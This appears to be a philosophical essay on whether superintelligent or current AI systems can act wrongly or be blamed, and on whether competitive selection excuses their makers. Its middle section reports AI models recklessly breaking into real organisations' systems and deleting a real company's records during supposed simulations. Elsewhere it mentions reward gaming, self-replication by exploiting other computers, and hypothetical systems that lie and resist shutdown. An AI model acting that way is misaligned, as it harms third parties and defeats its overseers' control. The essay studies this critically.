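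By these tests, natural selection might be evil too. Populations respond to their surroundings, they mutate without prompting, and even their mutation rates evolve. Floridi and Sanders might deny that a process spread over a whole species is an agent, but their three tests don't clearly rule it out. If natural selection is an agent, the first premise of the parity argument is false, because natural selection has crossed any reasonable threshold. But "evil" then means little more than "a source of bad results", which was all that remained of Williams's charge against natural selection.

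Floridi and Sanders are right to separate whether an agent can act wrongly from whether it is responsible. Semler (2025) keeps this separation in the Oxford thesis *On Artificial Moral Agency*, but holds that wrongdoing requires more than bad results. A patch of ice that injures a pedestrian has not acted, so it has not acted wrongly.

### What wrongdoing requires

*Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, by List, defines an intentional agent as something that has states representing how things are, states representing how it would like things to be, and the ability to act on both. Someone who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants some, and goes to get it meets all three conditions. List argues that companies meet them too. Social scientists cannot explain what a company does without treating it as having aims and beliefs, and this is a provisional reason to think it really has them.

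The same reasoning applies to a superintelligence. To predict its next move, an opponent would have to ask what it was trying to achieve, because studying the voltages in its circuits would not help. By contrast, when biologists say that natural selection "favours" a trait, they can replace the word with an equation and predict just as much.

For List, an intentional agent is responsible only if it can also judge right and wrong and respond appropriately to that judgement, has the information it needs, and has control over what it chooses. A hurricane does not meet these conditions however much damage it does, and wanting someone to answer for the damage does not make it responsible. Some companies do meet them. They have ethics committees, and outsiders can challenge what they do, argue with them and get reasons in reply. List sees nothing in the nature of electronic hardware to prevent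 an AI system from meeting the conditions too.

Semler distinguishes what an agent needs to act wrongly from what it needs to be responsible. To act wrongly, it must be able to act intentionally and must have moral concepts. A lion meets only the first condition, so on this account, as on Regan's, it does no wrong when it kills. A toddler who shares his toys only so that others will play with him doesn't qualify either, because he would stop sharing if that got him more time to play. Rowlands's animals have moral emotions but no moral concepts, so they presumably wouldn't qualify. To be responsible, an agent must also respond to moral reasons and understand why they matter. An older child who punches a classmate may act wrongly without yet being fully responsible for it.

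A superintelligence would probably have moral concepts, at least in the sense that it could use them. One test Semler discusses is whether a thinker can recombine its ideas. Anyone who can think that lying is useful and torture is wrong should also be able to think that torture is useful and lying is wrong. A machine that could negotiate with governments would very likely pass this test. If it also acted intentionally, on Semler's account it could do wrong, even if it was not responsible.

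Semler holds that an agent needs moral concepts to do wrong, because it would be unfair to hold agents to standards they cannot make sense of. That is a good reason not to blame them, but it is less clear that it stops their acts from being wrong. The requirement also has the odd result that if engineers removed every trace of morality from a machine's training, it could kill a thousand people and do no wrong, while a machine trained on some philosophy would do wrong by killing one. Semler could accept this, since the engineers would have done something terrible in the first case. Similarly, in one of Semler's examples, whoever puts a giraffe in charge of a bank's security has made a serious mistake, although the giraffe cannot steal.

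### Does wrongdoing require feeling?

Carissa Véliz thinks that no machine without feelings could be a moral agent. In *Moral Zombies* (2021), she compared algorithms to philosophers' zombies, imaginary beings that are physically just like people but have no experiences. She argued that one has to know what pain is like to understand what it means to hurt someone. She also argued that something that feels nothing cannot value anything, and so cannot act for moral reasons.

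If she is right, a machine running the power grid could not do right or wrong, whatever the value of v. If v were ten million pounds per death, the machine would cut off the smelter every time, but only because its formula contained a larger number. It would not care about the patients any more than a machine for which v was zero.

Semler replies that feelings are only one way for an agent to notice what matters morally. People notice that a stranger is in trouble partly because the sight upsets them, but they can also tell from experience or reasoning. Feelings sometimes mislead them, as when a frightened soldier fires too soon. Semler concludes that a zombie with all the abilities of a normal adult would be a moral agent.

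A person can take a pain seriously without having felt it. A doctor who has never had a kidney stone can understand well enough why her patient needs morphine. But she has felt other pains, so her case does not show that someone who had never felt anything could understand it too. A being with no feelings could still know that people dread pain and will give up almost anything to stop it, and that the dead lose everything they had planned. That seems enough for it to know which acts people have reason to object to, so its killings could presumably be wrong.

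Véliz's objection is more persuasive about blame. People who blame someone often want that person to feel guilty, and Semler accepts that punishment intended to make wrongdoers suffer may make no sense for a being that cannot suffer. But the objection does not restore the original comparison with natural selection, because a machine that felt nothing could still make plans and predict deaths.

### Knowing what is right and not caring

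The paperclip machine is possible only if a highly intelligent agent can have a pointless goal. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is the more general claim that more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any final goal, a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* defends the thesis against two objections.

One objection to the orthogonality thesis is that moral reasoning is part of intelligence. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that people can ask whether their goals are sensible, so a superintelligence whose goal is to make paperclips could too, and it should notice that paperclips are not worth the end of the world. Peter Railton suggests that a mind learns to notice moral facts together with other facts, and cites evidence that psychopaths also have other cognitive problems. Dung answers that these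 arguments concern what a superintelligence could work out, while the thesis is about what it wants. It might reason about ethics better than any philosopher and still have no wish to act on its conclusions. Changing its goal would lead to fewer paperclips, so its present goal gives it a reason not to change.

People sometimes give up their deepest goals after thinking about them. Dung replies that nobody loses the drive to breathe by thinking about it, and that an AI system's goals may be more like such drives. In reinforcement learning, engineers choose a numerical reward and the system learns to collect as much of it as possible. Systems that play video games have become very good at collecting worthless rewards, such as points for moving in endless circles instead of playing the game properly. Dung admits that nobody knows whether a system could acquire all the abilities of a superintelligence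 by pursuing just any reward. The examples therefore support the possibility of a brilliant and indifferent machine, but are little evidence of how likely one is.

Olle Häggström raises the other objection. Suppose there are objective moral truths and a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover them. Suppose also that moral internalism is true, so that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it. A superintelligence would then be motivated to do what is right. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65 per cent of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41 per cent towards internalism. Probably fewer accept both, because realists are more likely than others to reject internalism.

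Dung replies that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. If a machine says that killing is wrong and then kills everyone without hesitation, an internalist will say that it never sincerely judged killing to be wrong. This does not help the people it killed, and Dung calls it "not comforting."

Some internalists say that people who are completely unmoved by morality lack moral concepts. If they are right, and if wrongdoing requires moral concepts, as Semler thinks, then the machine does no wrong because it does not care about morality. But the same argument would excuse a contract killer who knows exactly what other people mean by "murder", can predict what they will condemn, and is not moved by any of it. Nobody would accept that excuse, so either there is more than one way to have a moral concept, or wrongdoing requires only that the agent can tell which acts are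 wrong.

Carlsmith describes a version of moral realism that fits the same case. On this view, an AI system might learn what is good from reason alone and still rebel, as the demons did in Christian tradition. In that tradition, knowing what God wanted did not make the demons less guilty.

### Is not caring an excuse?

The nearest human example is the psychopath, who on one common description knows which acts people call wrong but does not see that as a reason to avoid them. Semler thinks that if this description is accurate, a psychopath who hurts someone acts wrongly but is not responsible for it. The evidence is poor because there are few studies, many did not involve clinical psychopaths, and their findings conflict. The description may therefore fit an indifferent superintelligence better than it fits most real psychopaths.

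Many people will find Semler's conclusion too lenient. Wilby (2023), in *Sinful AI*, points out that we excuse a small child because the child cannot yet show proper regard for others, but we are more horrified by a sociopath for the same reason. Neither chose this incapacity. Wilby argues that different acts require different amounts of sympathy. Comforting someone who is very fragile takes unusual sympathy, so we should forgive a person who lacks it and does it badly, but seeing that one should not torture people takes hardly any. A sociopath may therefore have an excuse for being tactless at a funeral but not for torturing someone.

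Wilby concludes that the AI systems most capable of evil would be those with a weak capacity for sympathy, which take part in some of our moral practices but not others. It is harder to say whether a superintelligence with no sympathy at all could be blamed for a massacre. If blame requires at least a little sympathy, it could not, and a slightly kinder machine would, strangely, be more to blame for the same massacre. But if blame requires only the ability to recognise that massacres are wrong, the superintelligence could be blamed, because it would recognise this more reliably than we do.

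Defenders of the first view can say that it is unfair to blame someone for not being moved by reasons that could never have moved them. On the second view, people resent someone for knowingly harming them, and it makes no difference why that person did not care. Ordinary reactions to cold-blooded killers support the second view, but those reactions developed among humans, nearly all of whom can care about somebody. The same reactions may not be a good guide to judging a mind that could never care about anyone.

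Whether a superintelligence would do wrong is easier to settle than whether it would be to blame. If it acts intentionally and can recognise that its actions are wrong, it has everything that a wolf lacks on Semler's account, and much more than natural selection has. The parity argument therefore fails to show that the superintelligence's actions would not be wrong. Its conclusion about blame might still be correct, if blame requires the ability to care.

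It is very hard to tell whether a person could not respond to a reason or merely did not. On one account Semler describes, an agent responds to reasons if it would have acted differently had the reasons been different. Nobody can test this by putting a murderer back in the same room with one fact changed, but researchers can run that kind of test on software.

### Four break-ins and a charge of recklessness

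In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which describes four cases in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security exercises. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic had described three of the cases in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and at first thought them closer to operational failures, because the models repeatedly referred to everything around them as simulated. In September it withdrew that interpretation and said it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs.

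It now found two faults. One was biased reasoning, which meant interpreting evidence selectively to justify carrying on. The other was recklessness, a tendency to keep working on a task even when this could cause harm.

The most serious case involved the model Claude Mythos 5. Researchers reran it from points in the original record, after editing the evidence to make it clearer that the target was real. The model became more likely to admit that it might be doing real harm, but its behaviour hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies, shown pieces of the original evidence without the rest of the story, were much more likely to identify them as coming from a real system. A landlord who smells gas, tells himself it is probably the drains and lets the flat anyway does something similar. His mistake does little to excuse him if he would have recognised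 the smell at once in someone else's building.

Two other models responded more readily. One spent a long time testing whether the internet it could reach was real and wrongly decided it was a complete copy. It later realised its mistake and stopped at once, but in most reruns it carried on. The other knew its target was a real company but assumed the exercise covered it. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often.

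This behaviour makes some recent doubts about AI agency harder to maintain. Erskine (2024), in *AI and the future of IR*, defined moral agents as beings that can reflect on their actions and reasons and act on that reflection, and argued that AI systems of the time could not. Semler argued in January 2025 that existing systems had no mental states and so did not act intentionally. A model that gathers evidence about its own situation, discovers it was wrong and abandons its plan at least appears to do what Erskine described. But Anthropic warns that a model's written reasoning is an imperfect guide to what goes on inside it.

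Calling the models reckless clearly implies that what they did was bad, or at least dangerously likely to be. They put strangers' systems at risk, and one model deleted a real company's records. It is less clear whether the word also implies that they acted wrongly. Anthropic calls the behaviour "misaligned", which usually means that a system does not behave as its makers intended. That is also true of a rifle that goes off when dropped, and the rifle does no wrong. "Reckless" suggests more than this, because it is a criticism of how the models treated a risk they had evidence of.

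That fault would be wrongdoing in Semler's sense only if the models had intentions and moral concepts. There is some evidence that Claude models can use moral concepts. Anthropic mentions that one of them described price-fixing as unethical, then later justified fixing prices in a business test. If the models also had intentions, calling them "reckless" would mean judging that they acted wrongly, and perhaps criticising their character too.

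Anthropic does not say the models are blameworthy. It responded by changing their training, improving its monitoring and isolating its tests more carefully. This fits what Strawson called the objective attitude, in which we treat someone as a problem to manage rather than as a person to resent. We also put nets across slopes of loose rock, so taking such precautions leaves open whether anyone deserves blame.

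Mill said that nature kills with "perfect and absolute recklessness", but an earthquake cannot respond to evidence. Some of the Claude models stopped attacking, or attacked less often, when researchers changed the models' information, so they were reckless in a more literal sense than nature is. The experiments do not show why the models held back. A model may do so because an attack would hurt someone, or only because it has learned not to go outside an exercise, much as Semler's toddler shares his toys in order to play. To tell which, researchers would need to test a model when the rules permit an attack that would plainly hurt someone.

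## If harmful AI came out of competition and selection, would that excuse anyone?

Suppose companies keep copying whichever AI systems make the most money, and after many rounds the surviving systems lie to their users and resist attempts to switch them off, though nobody wanted this. The companies might say that competition left them no choice, and an admirer of the machines might add that nature has always replaced one form of life with another. To judge either excuse, we need to know how such systems could arise and how much of the process would be people's doing.

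### Wild or domesticated?

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that natural selection will shape AI systems and tend to make them selfish. He relied on Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, which AI systems seem to meet because they differ from one another, developers make new ones by copying and modifying old ones, and some versions spread more widely than others. By "selfish" Hendrycks meant behaviour that helps a system spread at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends anything. For example, an agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told "never break the law". It will probably make more money, so companies that use the law-abiding agent will lose business to companies that don't.

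Suppose that 1 per cent of business agents break the law when it pays, and that companies copy them 5 per cent more often than the others in each round. The ratio of law-breakers to law-abiding agents then grows by a factor of 1.05 per round. Law-breakers become the majority after 95 rounds, which is less than two years at one round a week. But if inspectors find and delete 10 per cent of the law-breakers in each round, the factor is 1.05 × 0.9 = 0.945, and the law-breakers gradually die out. Lewontin's conditions for natural selection hold with or without the inspections.

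The philosophers Boudry and Friederich make much the same reply to Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine?*. Dogs meet Lewontin's conditions too, but people decide which dogs breed. A dog that attacks people is seldom bred, so many breeds have become meek and obedient. Boudry and Friederich call this domestication, and it ends when animals "go feral" and regain control of their own reproduction. People still decide which AI systems to copy and release, and will presumably try to weed out those that show signs of selfishness. They think Hendrycks started from Lewontin's broad definition of natural selection but drew a conclusion that holds only for blind selection.

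They do not claim that domesticated systems are safe, since some breeders want fighting dogs and armies may want lethal machines. They agree with Hendrycks that AI systems that copied themselves without supervision and competed for money and computing time could be a grave danger.

The dispute grew in April 2026, when two biologists and an AI researcher published *Evolvable AI* in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguished "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment and control erodes. They fear that breeder scenarios could turn into ecosystem ones. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* summarises their reasons. AI developers select for intelligence, which helps a system to escape, whereas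 farmers selected animals for traits that do not. Any imperfect control also favours whatever evades it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. If the surviving law-breakers are the ones inspectors find hardest to recognise, the inspectors may soon catch only 2 per cent of them per round instead of 10. The factor is then about 1.03, and the law-breakers start to spread again.

Such systems would not have to be highly intelligent. The same summary mentions the rabies virus, which manipulates the mammals it infects. *Robot Evolution* similarly argues that evolving robots could do serious harm with no more than an animal's intelligence.

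Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answered that chess programs have become far stronger than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can act only on a chessboard, so it has no way to evade control. Boudry's other replies are better. Many users with different tastes who select AI systems are still breeders, just as thousands of medieval farmers were. And when a company finds that a model deceives people, it retrains the model, so deception is more likely to reduce a system's chances of being copied than to improve them, but only if the company notices it.

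Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, point out that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit prompting, some by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They accept that evolution did not produce this ability, but it could allow evolution to begin. They also warn that people can judge a complex system only by its behaviour, and so may miss a rare but catastrophic failure. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, replies that breeders always worked this way, since they knew nothing about genes, and that AI systems have been under "total domestication" throughout their existence. "Total" is hard to reconcile with the break-ins of 2026, though breaking into a computer is not the same as reproducing in it.

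Both sides now agree that blind evolution among AI systems would be dangerous and that nobody should release self-replicating agents. They disagree about how close this danger is. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) sides with Boudry and Friederich, arguing that people make AI systems submissive rather than domineering by selecting them for usefulness. It warns instead that a system that flatters its users may confirm their delusions. If so, even successful domestication can do harm.

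### Arithmetic for sale

An experiment from October 2026 shows how a market can produce a bad trait that nobody rewarded. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, 2026) put 20 AI agents in a market for 25 rounds and gave them problems such as multiplying two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtracting one product from the other. All the agents used the same model and differed only in their system prompts, the instructions a model receives before a task. Each agent began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, using a reworded copy of the prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors.

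In one version of the market, each wrong answer cost 500 units. Over 25 rounds, average accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent. In the other version, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for every token, or piece of text, they wrote. An agent writing the initial average of 309 tokens lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in its fifth round. By the end, the average had fallen to 160 tokens. Accuracy had dropped to 10 per cent, because models are better at arithmetic when they write out the steps.

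The researchers ran each version ten times. They also ran a version without payments, in which they replaced two agents at random in each round. Accuracy in that version went from 38 to 67 per cent, a change that was not statistically significant, so rewording the prompts does not by itself explain the collapse. Scheming does not explain it either, because the agents did not know the payment rule, received no feedback and had no memory of earlier rounds.

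This supports Hendrycks's view that competition can give AI systems bad traits without anyone wanting it. But carelessness with arithmetic is not selfishness. People also set the prices and decided how copying would work, as Boudry and Friederich would expect. Selection does not always work against good behaviour, either. In the mathematical model in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), it can favour a mix of self-directed behaviour and behaviour that benefits people, although mutual benefit alone does not guarantee this.

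Suppose a hospital buys its drug-dose calculations in the market that charges by the token. After a few months the doses are usually wrong, and a patient dies. The agents intended nothing. The manager only wanted to save money, but chose the payment rule and could have checked the answers.

### The next step of the universe

Some people think that if AI displaced humanity, nobody would need an excuse. The computer scientist Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, suggests in *The future of AI* that we can view AI as "the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe" and should embrace it with courage and pride. NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* reports that he expects the outcome to be an "unalloyed good". According to Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton told a 2023 conference that AI systems might become our "successors" and that people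 should not resist their rise.

In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark recalled Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, making a similar argument, that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. But being natural doesn't make something desirable, and anyone who says that AI should replace us because evolution is heading that way makes the same mistake Spencer made about the Poor Law.

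In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton argued that no government or organisation can settle how the whole world should be run. He also argued that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He concluded that AI or augmented humans will inevitably succeed us.

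Greater intelligence may not always bring greater power. At the 2023 conference, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google said there is virtually no record of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. Boudry mentions that our ancestors drove several species of large animals to extinction, which looks like an exception. These few extinctions are enough to make the danger credible, though not to establish a general law.

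Even if succession were inevitable, that would not justify whoever brought it about. Every murder victim would have died eventually, and no court accepts this as a defence. Inevitability could at most reduce what a single engineer contributes, if another engineer would have built the same machine a month later. But a burglar who takes a television from an unlocked house is still a thief, even if someone else would soon have taken it.

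Sutton describes succession as a product of design rather than more natural selection. He told Patel that people, animals and plants are "replicators", which can copy themselves without understanding how they work, and that the universe is now moving from an age of replication to an age of design. He counts the age of design as the universe's fourth great stage, after the formation of stars, planets and life. If he is right, the successors will exist because engineers designed them, and nobody can excuse the result as the work of blind evolution.

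He also thinks people should be proud of this transition. But pride makes sense only for something people had a part in. If the engineers may take pride in what their machines achieve, they cannot also say that a massacre by those machines was just the universe developing.

Sutton said that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people" and that we should try to make the future good. Patel accepted all four steps of Sutton's argument but still worried about the result. Sutton had suggested that we could choose to regard AI systems as our offspring, and Patel answered that the Nazis were human too, so kinship doesn't guarantee a good result. Sutton replied that humanity's record is poor and that most people have never had much say over events, such as who controls nuclear weapons. That is true, but having no say over nuclear weapons doesn't mean that people have agreed to die in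 a nuclear war.

### Would the successors be worth more?

A better argument for succession is that the successors would be more valuable than we are. They might be wiser, happier and far more numerous. Faggella's *Richard Sutton* belongs to a series of interviews about how to define and create a "worthy successor" to humanity. The phrase implies that some successors would be unworthy. A machine that felt nothing and cared only about paperclips would also be a successor, so a defender of succession has to explain what makes a successor worthy.

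The argument for succession must also consider a future that people and machines share. Suppose the future of humanity without such machines would be worth 1 unit, and a future of machines alone would be worth 100 units if they were sentient and nothing if they were not. If the chance that they are sentient is 5 per cent, replacing humanity has an expected value of 5 units, which is more than the value of a future without the machines. Now suppose people could live just as well on 1 per cent of the available resources, and the machines had the other 99 per cent. Sharing would have an expected value of 0.05 × 99 + 1 = 5.95 units. With these figures, even someone who cares only about total value should prefer sharing to replacement. Replacement is better only if people's share of the resources would be worth more when used by the machines than when used by people.

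Many people would reject the calculation altogether. A landlord may not kill a gloomy tenant to make room for a family, however much happier the family would be. But if people freely chose to have fewer children, and machines gradually took over their work, nobody would have died to make room for the machines. The claim that the successors would be more valuable might support such a peaceful handover, but on most theories of ethics it could not justify killing people to replace them.

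Rifat reports that Sutton considers it arrogant to presume that human goals are best. Sutton has a point, but it would also be arrogant to presume that an unknown successor's goals are better. Sutton also objects that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves. If they can suffer or have lives of their own, this is a serious objection to some ways of controlling them. It does not follow that we must let them take over, because freeing a slave does not give him the right to displace everyone else.

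### Who are we to complain?

If a superintelligence took whatever it wanted at people's expense, it might seem hypocritical of them to object, because they treat other animals the same way. Humans and their livestock make up more than 96 per cent of the mass of all mammals, according to Boudry and Friederich, who also recall Stuart Russell's remark that the fate of gorillas now depends on us. People confine pigs in crates, and many who buy the meat have no better reason than that they like bacon.

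The charge is a good reply to one defence of eating meat. Some people say we are allowed to kill pigs because we are much more intelligent than they are. By the same principle, a superintelligence would be allowed to kill us. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has to give up the principle and find another reason for treating pigs as we do.

It would be hard to justify protecting people but not pigs on the grounds that people make plans and agreements. Newborn babies don't make them either, and a superintelligence could insist on some further ability that no human has. We would have to explain why the line should fall exactly where it protects us. If we say instead that a painful death is bad for whoever suffers it, we have a clear objection to a superintelligence killing us painfully, but also to a good deal of farming.

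The charge does not show that the superintelligence would do nothing wrong. The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued in 2006 that people can lose the right to condemn an act even if the condemnation would be true. If a burglar comes home to find that thieves have emptied his house, it is absurd for him to lecture them about respect for property. But the thieves still did wrong by robbing him, and his neighbours, who have never stolen anything, can condemn them for it.

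Many of the victims would not be hypocrites anyway. Babies have not harmed pigs, and neither have people who have avoided animal products all their lives. A machine that turned everything into paperclips would also kill the pigs and gorillas.

The machine could not justify itself by pointing to what people did, either. If it is wrong to kill weaker beings for convenience, the machine is also wrong to do it. If it is not wrong, people did nothing that the machine could hold against them. A machine that killed people to save pigs would have a different argument, based on results, but it would have to explain why it did not close the farms instead.

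### The people who do the selecting

People choose the rules by which AI systems succeed or fail, whereas nobody chose the rules of the competition that produced the parasitoid wasp. Bryson (2025), in *Engineering and Responsibility*, objects to talk of "human-AI co-evolution" because we engineer these systems, which she holds gives us a different kind of responsibility from any we have towards true evolution. She would say the same about changes that AI causes in human genes, since people can be aware of what they are doing.

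The domestication argument, which Boudry and Friederich offered as reassurance, leads to a similar conclusion, because if people control which systems reproduce, they are also answerable for what they breed. Boudry accepts this for systems bred to keep users hooked, which he compares to cigarettes that tobacco companies designed to be addictive. He says such harm "still derives from human intentions like profit-making". Even when AI systems design their own successors, *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) expects people to decide, at least at first, which systems get computing power and therefore which lineages grow.

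A company may answer that it had to keep up with its rivals. Suppose two companies can each spend three months testing a new model for dangerous behaviour or release it at once. If both test, each earns £6 billion. If only one tests, it earns £1 billion and its rival earns £8 billion. If neither tests, accidents drive customers away and each earns £3 billion. Each company earns more by skipping the tests, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both test than if neither does.

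This is a real excuse up to a point, because a company that tests alone may lose most of its business without making anyone safer. But it is weaker than the excuse of the driver with a gunman in the back seat, who stood to lose a child. The companies could also ask for a law that binds them both. If the law imposed a £2.5 billion fine for skipping the tests, each would earn more by testing, whatever the other did. Directors who lobby against such a law cannot then claim that competition forced them to skip the tests.

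The history of other technologies also counts against the excuse. Boudry and Friederich point out that flying became much safer while airlines competed fiercely, because passengers, regulators and courts all punished airlines for accidents. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious security failures, and the legal settlements helped bankrupt the airline. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft, because it has many more uses and engineers often cannot explain why a system does what it does. Still, competition rewards whatever customers, courts and governments make profitable, so they share the responsibility for what it rewards.

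### The responsibility gap

The engineers could also argue that they could not have known what their system would do. We normally hold the maker or operator of a machine responsible for what it does because they can control it. But a machine that keeps learning after its release may act on rules that nobody wrote or can predict. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that in such cases nobody has enough control to be fairly held responsible, and he called this problem the responsibility gap.

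In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow imagined an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Its programmers may have warned the army that it could choose its own targets, and the officer who sent it out did not know that it would choose those soldiers. Sparrow thought that we could hold the weapon itself responsible only if we could punish it, and a machine cannot suffer. He concluded that it is wrong to use such weapons, because a just war requires that someone be responsible for the deaths in it.

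Sparrow's conclusion limits the use of the responsibility gap as an excuse. If nobody can answer for what a weapon does, that is a reason not to deploy it, and whoever deploys it anyway can be blamed for that decision. Similarly, a man who releases a tiger in a shopping centre can predict that it may attack someone, even if he cannot predict whom. We can blame him for releasing the tiger even though nobody controlled its every movement.

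The hospital manager is in a similar position. Researchers already knew that models do arithmetic better when they write more, so anyone who charged by the token had reason to check the answers. Pilgrim and colleagues chose this example because the connection was well known, and they warn that other connections may be harder to anticipate. Suppose charging by the token had instead made the agents rude to nurses, for reasons nobody understood. We could not blame the manager for failing to foresee that, but we could blame the manager for changing nothing after months of complaints from the nurses.

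Philosophers have proposed other ways to close the gap. Sven Nyholm thinks that people and machines usually act together, with the people in charge, so we should judge a commander as we judge the leader of a team. Sebastian Köhler replies that people are responsible because they use the machine as an instrument, not because they collaborate with it. Maximilian Kiener suggests that people can take responsibility voluntarily, even for harm that was not their fault. John Danaher, by contrast, thinks that we should sometimes welcome a gap, because it can spare people from answering for tragic choices. His view is more attractive when every option was terrible than when a company cut three months of testing to save time.

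Someone can owe compensation without being to blame. List has proposed backing AI systems with assets or insurance to pay fines and damages when the systems cause harm. This would help the dead patient's family, but it would not establish who had done wrong. Cheap insurance could also make companies careless.

The gap would be widest if AI systems went feral. After thousands of generations without supervision, their behaviour might have little to do with anything their original developers decided. But people have released things that multiply before. In 1859 a settler named Thomas Austin released about two dozen rabbits on his estate in Australia so that he could shoot them, and their descendants stripped much of the continent of vegetation. A developer who released a self-copying agent today could hardly plead ignorance as Austin could, because biologists have described the danger in a leading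 scientific journal.

Something terrible may still happen even when everyone takes proper care. Then nobody is to blame, as with the epidemic that no engineer could have stopped. We should not expect many such cases while companies are releasing systems they know they do not fully understand.

### Should we blame the machine?

In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), P. F. Strawson observed that if someone steps on my hand, the pain may be the same whether he did it by accident or out of contempt. I will resent him only in the second case, because resentment is a reaction to his attitude towards me. Resentment, gratitude and forgiveness belong to what Strawson called the participant attitude, in which we deal with others as people who owe us some regard and can return ours. He contrasted this with the objective attitude, in which we only manage people.

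Strawson distinguished two reasons we might stop resenting someone. If a man steps on my hand because he did not see it, I stop resenting the act but still regard him as someone I could resent. If he is a very small child or seriously deranged, I may stop regarding him as someone I could resent, at least for the time being. "The model thought it was in a simulation" is a plea of the first kind, and "it is only a machine" is a plea of the second. A company that makes both pleas is treating the model as a being that could have shown regard for others while also denying that it is one.

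It is hard to feel that the hospital's arithmetic agents showed contempt for the patient, because they did not know there was a patient. It would be more natural to resent a superintelligence that knew exactly whom it was killing. But Strawson also noted that we can adopt the objective attitude towards ordinary adults, sometimes just to escape the strain of dealing with them. So being able to treat a machine as something to manage does not show that this is the only appropriate way to treat it.

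In *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, Altehenger and Menges (2024) mainly discuss whether it makes sense to blame AI systems, which they distinguish from whether such systems can be blameworthy. They consider systems that are intentional agents in List's sense, and argue that if blaming these systems would do enough of the good that blaming people does, we have a reason to blame them, though other reasons may outweigh it.

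Altehenger and Menges do not count retribution among the benefits of blame, because they deny that harming the guilty is good in itself. They also doubt that blame could harm present AI systems, which probably feel nothing and have no general desire to avoid blame. But blame also changes how people behave in future, and they think it can usefully change how AI systems behave too.

Whether blame changes an AI system's behaviour depends on how the system learns. If a user tells a chatbot that it was wrong to invent a reference, it may apologise and be more careful for the rest of the conversation. A lasting change usually requires retraining, which engineers can do without anger. But Altehenger and Menges use "blame" broadly enough to include calmly ending a friendship. A company that retrains a model because it judges that the model behaved recklessly may therefore be blaming it in their sense,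 although in Strawson's terms the company is taking the objective attitude.

An obvious objection to blaming people merely because it is useful is that it would be unfair to those who did not deserve it. This objection is much weaker if blame cannot hurt its target. So a machine's lack of feeling, which makes retribution against it pointless, also makes it easier to defend blaming it because doing so is useful. If AI systems could suffer from blame, we would again have to ask whether they deserved it.

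Many people already blame machines. In *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021), Michael Stuart and Markus Kneer gave 513 participants a story about an agent that knowingly risks causing serious harm. The agent was a human, a group such as a company, or a robot run by AI, and the harm either happened or didn't. Participants rated how wrong the act was, how much blame the agent deserved, whether it knew of the risk, and whether it wanted to do harm. Their ratings were fairly similar for all three kinds of agent. Participants could also say that the robot "knew" only metaphorically, but they generally didn't.

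People usually blame someone more when an act turns out badly, but participants blamed the robot less when harm followed than when it did not. Stuart and Kneer suggest that people may sense a danger that the responsible humans will escape blame. The experiment did not test this explanation directly, and others are possible.

Another experiment by the same researchers, *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (2021), suggests that the danger is real. In it, 347 participants read about an AI system that risked poisoning people by using a new fertiliser. The system's abilities varied between participants. The more sophisticated the system seemed, the more willing people were to say that it had knowingly taken the risk, and the more they blamed it. They also shifted blame away from the person using it.

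These findings show that a company could benefit from presenting its product as a being with a mind of its own, particularly after an accident. They do not show that people assign blame correctly. Blaming one culprit does not make another less to blame. Two people who rob a bank together are each fully to blame. So even if it makes sense to blame the agents that got the doses wrong, the manager who paid for them by the token and never checked the answers is no less to blame.
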